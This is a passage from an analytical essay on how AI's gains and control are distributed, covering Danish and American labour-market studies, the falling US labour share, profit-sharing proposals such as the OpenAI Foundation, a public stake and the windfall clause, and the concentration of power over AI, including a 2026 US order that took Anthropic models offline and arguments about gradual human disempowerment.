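The most precise evidence on pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in the same 11 occupations as their earlier study of ChatGPT use. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how pay changed after ChatGPT came out for chatbot users and similar non-users.

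Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and those who said chatbots saved them a lot of time. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks for the same employer, so at least some of the benefit presumably went to employers as extra work.

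A 2% effect on a $50,000 salary is $1,000, about seven times the median user's gain. The study is therefore reassuring about large losses but can't show whether premise 4 holds for the typical user. It also compares users with non-users in the same occupations, so it would miss a loss to both groups if clients started paying everyone in an occupation less because AI can do part of the work. Its records end in December 2024, before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

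Chatbot users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. There were too few of them to raise the average. Ambitious people may also be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, in which case chatbots caused only part of the difference.

American evidence on pay is a little more positive. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations with more tasks that language models could help with, and that unemployment in those occupations hardly changed.

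### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

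Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

So far, the loss seems to fall on people who don't get hired, such as graduates who can't find a first job. Studies of wages leave them out because they have no salary.

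Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but have become sensitive to how they are set up. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies.

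Government data show something similar. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Tucker at the US Census Bureau that found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of that decline to monetary policy. Meng and Chen add that young people in these jobs also fell behind long before chatbots, during and after the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

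Danish records give the best reason to doubt that firms are replacing junior workers with chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots were replacing junior workers, those workplaces should have cut the most jobs. Other possible explanations include a general slowdown in office hiring, and employers everywhere hiring less because they expect AI to improve.

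### How much job loss the studies could miss

Most American studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear fall in employment. Meng and Chen asked how large a fall would have to be for those studies to detect it.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In the worst case, employers would cut jobs to match every hour saved, eliminating the equivalent of roughly 2 to 4 million American jobs, mostly in the occupations that use AI most.

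On Meng and Chen's scale, the worst case, in which every hour that AI saves removes an hour of employment, corresponds to a loss of 0.36 for each unit of working time spent with AI. They recalculated a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and found that the data were compatible with any loss up to 0.39. A study can therefore find no clear effect even in the worst case.

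The calculation doesn't show that millions of jobs have disappeared, and it depends on assumptions about how AI use varies between occupations. But a company can't cite these studies as proof that its users have lost nothing. The studies could also miss a modest increase in jobs.

### The American labour share

American workers' share of output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. Hourly pay after inflation had fallen by 0.1% over the year, even though output per hour had risen.

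Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened too early to blame on AI. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It fell by 1.8%, or about one percentage point, in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. So about ten of the eleven points had been lost by mid-2025. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains largely to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Profit margins also reached a record.

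Haver Analytics, an economic data company, uses a measure that excludes taxes on production and imports. On that measure, the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and AI had not pushed it lower by early 2026. Part of the difference may come from the tariffs the United States introduced in 2025, which raise the measured value of output without going to workers or owners.

Daco doesn't think the share will necessarily stop falling at 50%. He points out that large firms usually capture the early gains from a new technology. In the 1990s, cheaper software spread through the economy and wages then rose, but nothing guarantees that AI will take the same course.

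### Who owns the companies

If AI shifts income from workers to owners, the effect on a household depends on what the household owns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held 27%. That left 47% for employees and other investors. The 26% and 27% figures appear in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. New investors since then will have reduced the existing holders' percentages.

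Ordinary savers own part of the AI industry through pension and index funds that hold Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. For someone with $100,000 in such a fund, a 0.14% rise, or $140, is worth as much as the median user's yearly gain from chatbots. But few people have that much invested. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households, and the poorer half own about 1%, according to Federal Reserve figures. Axios concluded in July 2026 that investors, technology giants and heavy users were getting the clearest gains from AI. Some of these gains may not last, because share prices can fall.

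AI use is therefore much more widespread than substantial share ownership. More than half of working-age Americans use generative AI, and most users pay nothing, but few people have ever owned enough shares to live on the returns.

### Which countries get the money

Microsoft estimates that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South. American companies collect most of the AI revenue outside China, so when a programmer in Nairobi pays $20 for a subscription, almost all of the money leaves Kenya.

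Much of the money then leaves the United States, because American companies buy most of their AI hardware abroad. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached a pace of $450 billion a year in 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and its economy grew faster in 2025 than in any year since 2010. South Korea makes much of the memory, and Mexico assembles many of the servers. Selling parts to the AI industry can enrich a country, but the world's poorest countries don't make these parts.

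International organisations mostly expect AI to widen the gap between countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper, projected that AI would add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, because rich countries have more jobs that AI can help with and are better prepared to use it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in December 2025 of a "great divergence" that could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. These are all projections based on judgments about which tasks AI can do, and those judgments quickly become outdated.

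There is also a serious case that poor countries could gain more from AI than rich ones. If AI affects fewer jobs in poor countries, their workers have less to lose. These countries are short of doctors, lawyers, agronomists and engineers, so cheap expertise should be worth more there than where experts are plentiful. The economist David Autor has argued that AI could let more people do work that now requires scarce expertise, and Humlum and Vestergaard interpret the job switchers in their study as support for that idea. In several experiments, including one with customer support agents, the least experienced workers gained most from AI.

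Those experiments mostly gave people a well-defined task and an employer who could check the results. The Kenyan business owners in the trial by Otis and colleagues had to decide for themselves which advice to follow, and the weaker ones did worse. Who gains may depend largely on whether newer models can supply judgment as well as information.

Poor countries can also lose work that they do for rich ones. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. Suppose American companies replaced 100,000 of them with AI, and each had earned $5,000 a year. Filipinos would still have free access to chatbots, but they would lose $500 million a year in wages, and the savings would go to American companies, their customers and their AI suppliers.

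Wage inequality and wealth inequality may also move in opposite directions. IMF researchers who modelled the British economy in 2025 found that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing well-paid workers but increase wealth inequality, because well-paid people own more of the capital that AI makes more valuable.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

Altman wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" but didn't say which. Several proposals would share some of the money that AI makes, but only the OpenAI Foundation already has a large sum.

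At the end of 2025, the Foundation, which legally controls OpenAI, held $140.2 billion of the company's equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. This total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. If it sold everything at that price and shared the money equally, each of the world's 8 billion people would get a one-time payment of about $21.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its assets so far. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations, according to Slashdot's report. That is about 0.02% of its year-end assets, but the comparison is harsh because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million on hand and got its stake in OpenAI in late October. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*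 (2026). A billion dollars is about 0.6% of its assets, or 12 cents for each person in the world. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. Its OpenAI shares are also hard to sell because the company hasn't yet listed.

In March 2026, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, set out four areas for the OpenAI Foundation's work, one of which was jobs and economic impact (Taylor (2026), *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion that year as an early part of a $25 billion commitment (The Next Web, *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*). By October, its home page listed three priority programmes: curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and supporting civil society. Jobs were no longer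 listed as a priority there, though the Foundation may still be working on them.

The OpenAI Foundation's money goes to organisations rather than individuals. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, DC, an average of about $307,000 each. The nonprofits can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. Other work reaches beyond the United States, including a project on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, and a cure for a disease could benefit people everywhere.

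The Foundation would get little credit for any of this under an income-based measure. That is partly a flaw in the measure, since a new malaria drug might do more for a poor family than a cash payment. But a bookkeeper who has lost her job can't claim anything from the Foundation.

If AI moves a lot of income from workers to AI companies, OpenAI's shares should rise in value, and the Foundation should have more to give away when people need it more. But OpenAI's other owners would still gain nearly three dollars for every dollar the Foundation gained.

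### A public stake in OpenAI

A public wealth fund would pay people directly. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the stake would be 1% to 5% and that the shares, rather than taxpayers' money, would start a fund that passes its returns on to citizens.

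The Foundation's filing implies that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025. At that valuation, a 5% stake is worth $27 billion, or about $79 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $3.20 annually. OpenAI's value has almost certainly risen since, but the company would have to be worth about $23 trillion for the payment to match the median user's $138 a year. Contributions from other AI companies would reduce the amount needed from OpenAI.

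Alaska has run a fund like this since the 1970s, using part of its oil revenue. It often pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The fund can afford this because it holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each.

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises a conflict of interest. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by imposing a rule that hurt OpenAI's profits, even if the rule protected the public. It would also have a reason to favour OpenAI over rivals it had no stake in.

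The fund would pay only Americans. A foreign government could buy AI shares for its own citizens. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, but Malawi has no such savings to invest.

### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits with the whole world is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford put forward in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The idea is that the promise costs little to make early, when nobody knows which company, if any, will make such profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly, perhaps through an independent trust, but the proposal leaves open whether people would get cash, public services or something else.

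The share would rise with the company's profits, measured as a percentage of world output. In the proposal's example, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at about $120 billion of profit, close to what the most profitable technology companies earned in 2025.

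A company that makes $1 trillion a year, like the one with ten owners, would owe 1% of $880 billion, or $8.8 billion, which is $1.10 for each person in the world. If it made $5 trillion, it would owe about $771 billion, or $96 each. At these rates, the clause would give each person almost nothing until one company is far larger than any today, and it would collect nothing if twenty AI companies made $100 billion each.

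OpenAI once had a limit that worked somewhat like this. From 2019, its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the limits with ordinary shares. The Foundation's 26% stake is worth a lot even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, a case in which the old limits might have brought it very little. But if profits became enormous, in the kind of future OpenAI's mission is about, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit most of them.

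Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, but they will choose who receives it.

### Taxes on AI

Governments don't need a company's consent to tax it. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so the government already has a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than a 5% stake would give it. But a stake can gain value before the company makes any taxable profit.

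Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments could take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in August 2026, so a 3% tax on it would raise about $3.2 billion a year, or $9 per American. AI companies would probably pass some of the tax on to customers through higher prices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have also helped raise $500 million, or about $3 per American worker, for a retraining scheme called RAISE US, according to Axios.

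Other countries can tax what AI companies sell to their residents, much as Britain has taxed the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2% since 2020. But a poor country with millions of ChatGPT users could raise almost nothing this way if most of them use the free version, because a free account involves no sale.

The table compares the proposals. The wealth-fund row uses OpenAI's value at the end of 2025, the tax row uses revenue from August 2026, and the windfall rows use the two imaginary companies.

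| Proposal | Who gets the money | Amount per person | People outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's first $1 billion | Nonprofits and researchers | 12 cents worldwide | Some |
| Wealth fund with 5% of OpenAI | American citizens | About $3 a year | No |
| Windfall clause, $1 trillion profit | Humanity, by a method not yet settled | $1.10 a year | Yes |
| Windfall clause, $5 trillion profit | Humanity, by a method not yet settled | $96 a year | Yes |
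| 3% tax on model revenue | The US government | About $9 a year | No |

The median American user values AI at $138 a year, so free access is currently worth more to that user than any of these payments would be. The payments could grow a great deal if AI companies' profits do. But a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her $5,000 salary to an American chatbot would get nothing from the wealth fund or the tax, however large they became.

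## Who controls AI that everyone can use

People can use AI, gain from it and even receive a share of its profits without having any say in how it is controlled. Only a power-based measure, which tracks who controls AI, would show this. By late 2026, more than a billion people could do things with free assistants that they couldn't do before. But a few companies decided what those assistants would do and who could use them, and in June 2026 the US government overruled one of those companies.

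### Power from AI and power over AI

A free assistant gives people a lot of power to do things. A tenant can use one to find the lease clause her landlord has broken, and a small union can use one to check an employer's accounts. But users of free products have very little power over the AI itself, which would mean setting its rules, price and limits, withdrawing it, or deciding what the company builds next.

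OpenAI's treatment of its older model GPT-4o illustrates the difference. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI then restored the model for paying users but withdrew it again on 13 February 2026, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o users had shaped the personality of newer models.

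OpenAI had a reasonable case for withdrawing GPT-4o, since the newer models could do more and running old ones takes computing power that other people could use. Users had some influence, because they got about six more months of access by complaining. But the people OpenAI says it listened to were Plus and Pro subscribers, who could cancel their payments, and free users never got GPT-4o back.

### The order of 12 June 2026

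On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Its less powerful models stayed available.

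Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which block access to the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and would unlock similar abilities in rival models that the government had taken no action against. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its own model as dangerous.

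The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos a week earlier. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The dispute therefore left the government with more influence over what the public can use.

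Most people who lost access to Fable can't vote in American elections. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no company that kept a publicly released model from Europeans in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier for them than European regulation. Switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

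### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom fits this problem. Pettit and other republicans (in the philosophical sense, not the American party) think freedom requires more than the absence of interference, contrary to a common view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their central value as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power". A person who can interfere with someone else at will dominates them, even without ever interfering.

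The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives a harsh order, but the slave still has to stay in his favour. Republicans have therefore equated freedom with not being subject to anyone, "even a benevolent and protective despot", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Using a free assistant is nothing like slavery, but a shopkeeper who relies on one to write her letters, keep her accounts and deal with officials has some reason to follow its owner's rules, even those she thinks are foolish.

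The philosopher Frank Lovett counts power over someone as domination only if that person depends on the relationship and the power is arbitrary. He measures dependence by how hard it would be for them to leave, and power is arbitrary when no effective rules or procedures control it. Without these conditions, almost every useful relationship would count as domination. A supermarket can close a branch and an employer can dismiss a worker, yet few people would call every customer and employee dominated. A city council can close a public library, but its power isn't arbitrary, because it has to hold a meeting, give reasons and face the voters.

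Suppose an assistant is worth $500 a year to the shopkeeper, the best alternative is worth $460, and moving her records takes $20 worth of her time. Losing the assistant would then cost her $60 in the first year, so its owner has little power over her. In the world with ten owners and a single assistant, she would lose the full $500. A government order that made every provider cut her off at once would also cost her far more than $60, so it is more dangerous to her than a decision by one company.

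*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to "arbitrary and unaccountable power". For chatbots, this claim is too strong if most people can change providers in a few minutes. It is more convincing for algorithms that people can't avoid, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The claim about chatbots will become stronger if people give a single company's agent access to their email and money and let it learn their habits.

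Anthropic's complaint about the June order was close to the republican objection to arbitrary power. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and its own users could ask Anthropic for the same kind of process.

### Who owns the computers

Control of AI depends heavily on computing power, because nobody can train or run a large model without it. Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power that manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The data don't include every owner, so the true shares may be somewhat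 lower.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the most popular chatbots, rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which sell rival assistants. Like their own users, the two companies depend on suppliers, but long contracts give them far more protection than a free account gives a user.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Roughly half served customers, and half went to research and training. The first half comes to about one chip for every 1,150 users, who also shared those chips with businesses. Users have no say in how OpenAI uses the research half, which determines what the company will be able to offer next.

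Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories don't use most of the available computing power, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. A university or a foreign government can still rent enough to run a good model, but probably from one of the five big owners.

### Concentration among chatbots

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share, in percentage points, and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000. American merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

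Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of how web visits were divided among seven large chatbots. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all seven was about 3,970, down from about 6,040 in February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5%. The market has become much less concentrated, but its index is still more than twice the 1,800 above which American regulators consider a market highly concentrated.

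Web visits don't include use of phone apps, the assistant inside WhatsApp or Chinese chatbots such as Doubao, so the index for all AI use is probably lower. The business market looks similar. In a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI took about 56% of spending on models, with Anthropic and Google gaining on it. Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, is an investor in OpenAI.

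Open-weight models have done little to change this. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and nearly as good. The paper attributes this gap to developers' switching costs, since their applications come to rely on one company's interface. When OpenAI changed how developers could reach GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed costly migrations.

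Ordinary users can switch chatbots more easily. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by about 23 percentage points in the year to May 2026, but that its phone app held up better. Similarweb attributes this to web users being able to change chatbots mid-search without installing anything. Nobody regularly measures how much time people spend switching or which files and settings they lose. A researcher could pay people to move to a rival for a month and record both.

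### Unreleased models and users' votes

A company that keeps its best model to itself has power that its users don't. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. It adds that companies have since become quicker to release new models, probably because of competition.

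AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, in contrast, argues that the gap between staff and public access could widen. A company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason to withhold it, and some systems may never be released. Both predictions could be right, but for different models. Competition pushes companies to release whatever customers will pay for, but a model whose main value is in building its successor may be worth more if kept secret. Companies could settle the question by publishing the dates when staff first used each model and when the public first could.

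Users of the leading chatbots have no formal rights of control. They don't elect directors or vote on model rules, and no panel of users can veto a decision.

| What to count | Latest figure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power that five companies own | 71%, end of 2025 | Up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Concentration index for chatbot visits | About 3,970, October 2026 | Down from about 6,040 in February 2025 | Calculated from Momentic |
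| Months from training or first internal use to release | 7 for GPT-4, 10 for o1 | Shorter since, but no regular figures | Redwood Research |
| Cost of switching for users | Unknown | Probably rising with personal agents | None |
| Binding votes for users | None | None | None |

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some changes to its rules, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012, the company proposed abolishing the votes. About 668,000 people voted on the proposal the following month, 88% of them against the changes. That was less than 0.1% of Facebook's billion users, far short of the roughly 300 million needed, so the company went ahead. Most users of a free product may not want to spend time governing it, but this vote wasn't a fair test of that because the threshold was unrealistically high.

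### Losing the power to say no

Most people get much of their power from being needed by employers and governments, not from voting on company rules. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove that need, and that people could lose their influence even while they enjoy excellent free services.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because both depend on human labour. A government that ruins its people loses taxes and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders.

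The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do almost all the work that firms and governments need, at lower cost than people.
2. Competition forces them to use it, because those that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. Firms and governments then have less reason to look after people.
4. Votes and laws don't make up for this, because whoever profits from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture.

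People could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. They warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the relative kind. Everyone could have an excellent free assistant, and perhaps a basic income too, and still be unable to change anything important.

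Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI to oil. Some governments that rely on oil revenue neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Schools and courts make citizens more productive, which raises revenue for a government that taxes wages but does little for one funded by oil. Drago and Laine expect governments to behave the same way if they come to rely on taxes from AI companies.

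Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign that the curse is taking hold if ordinary rich countries started to rely on AI companies for revenue the way some countries rely on oil. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich countries), taxes on corporate profits made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Tracking these shares would give some warning, because tax revenue is likely to shift well before governments abandon their schools.

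### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The comparison with oil is the best evidence for the argument, but it is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell 94%, from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only 59%, from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers spend on welfare when they fear for their own survival.

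That explanation weakens the argument, because income from resources clearly doesn't make neglect of the population inevitable. It also makes the argument more worrying. If Oman's rulers built clinics because they feared an uprising, the clinics depended on people's ability to threaten the rulers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance and policing much more effective, which would reduce that threat.

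Norway is harder for the pessimists to explain. It had a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund. Drago and Laine treat a richer and more unequal Norway as the best outcome available once AI does all the work. But Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages, so their country doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people's work or taxes. Researchers also disagree about the wider evidence. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Others have found such an effect in the period since the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries.

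Premise 1 is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks more plausible now than when the two works came out, because AI improved very quickly through 2026. But the argument also requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, including physical work and policing, and economists have so far found no general fall in employment.

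Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and managers' inertia could slow the process. They also answer the common objection that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. They write that parents may well want human teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to pay for schools. This answer assumes what it needs to prove, because voters have often made governments pay for things that earn no return.

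People can keep political power after the economy stops needing their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most rich countries they receive large pensions and expensive medical care, partly because they vote in great numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and that human officials and police still carry out what voters decide. No country has ever tested whether voting rights would survive without any of these conditions.

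American workers' share of output has fallen by about eleven percentage points since 2000, and they have kept the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share as remarkably stable over the past century, but they use a different measure. A decline of this size doesn't end a democracy by itself, though we can infer little from it about the effects of a decline to nearly zero.

If the argument is right, wide access to AI isn't a mistake, but it isn't enough, because a free account lets people use AI without giving them control over it. Drago and Laine themselves want ordinary people to have AI. They would favour tools that make workers more valuable over tools that replace them, and they want the user, rather than a company, to control the AI.

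### The case that access is itself a spread of power

OpenAI's leaders think putting AI in everyone's hands is one of the best protections against concentrated power. Altman and Pachocki write that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them "more resilient, adaptable, and free". If many people have capable AI, more of them can find security flaws, check what officials say and start businesses that compete with established ones. In 2015, OpenAI's founders said they feared the obvious alternative, in which a few companies and governments keep AI for themselves.

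Wide access also creates a constituency of people who rely on a product and will complain if a government or company takes it away. Their complaints may have had little to do with Fable's return, which followed negotiations between Anthropic and the administration, but few politicians would want to deprive hundreds of millions of people of their assistant for a year.

Competition also protects users. ChatGPT's loss of market share shows that users leave when rivals improve, and Egan and colleagues found that even paying customers switch quickly. A company that fears losing users has to treat them fairly well, even if they never vote on anything.

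Open-weight models give people more control, because nobody can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Epoch AI estimated that in 2026 they were about four months behind the best closed models. They protect even people who will never run one, because a company can't treat its users very badly when they could switch to a free model that is nearly as good. That protection lasts only as long as someone keeps releasing new versions.

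Finally, some control over AI protects the public. Everyone would be less safe if nobody could withdraw a model found to be helping criminals attack hospitals. This makes restricted releases, such as that of Mythos, easier to defend than most other uses of a company's power, provided the company explains them and someone outside it can check the explanation.

These are good arguments that a chatbot user in 2026 is in a much better position than the shopkeeper with a single supplier. They are strongest on price and quality, where companies compete, and weaker where companies all do the same thing or answer to the same government. Leaving also gives people no say in what companies build. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Someone who objects can move to Claude or Gemini, but that won't stop OpenAI from pursuing this.

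Altman and Pachocki seem to recognise this. They write that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, "not only" the companies that build the most capable systems. They support an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary. They also say OpenAI doesn't want to automate everything, because doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous. If OpenAI and its rivals held to that limit, people would keep some of the bargaining power that Drago and Laine expect them to lose, but competition could make the limit hard to maintain.

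### Asking the public about the rules

AI companies have tried several times to consult the public. In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams to test ways for people to help decide how AI should behave, and it later set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people in many countries to judge possible answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and turned down or postponed others.

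In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles but didn't release it. The company later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude.

Both consultations led to changes, which many public consultations do not. But the companies chose the questions, the participants, and which answers to accept. The questions were about how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked the public whether it should build a more powerful model, how much it should charge, or who should own it.

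Citizens' assemblies have more independence because governments or charities usually run them. They bring together a random sample of residents, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI with 60 people over three weekends in early 2024, while it was chairing meetings of the EU's member governments. The assembly came too late to affect the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, because negotiators had already agreed on the text. An assembly would have more power if a company or parliament promised in advance to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why not.

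### Public models and equal treatment

A government can also build its own AI. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with its training methods and data sources. Anyone can study, change or run it without permission. It was already well behind the best commercial models at release, and it has been used far less than ChatGPT. Its main practical effect has been to show that a small country can train a competent model openly.

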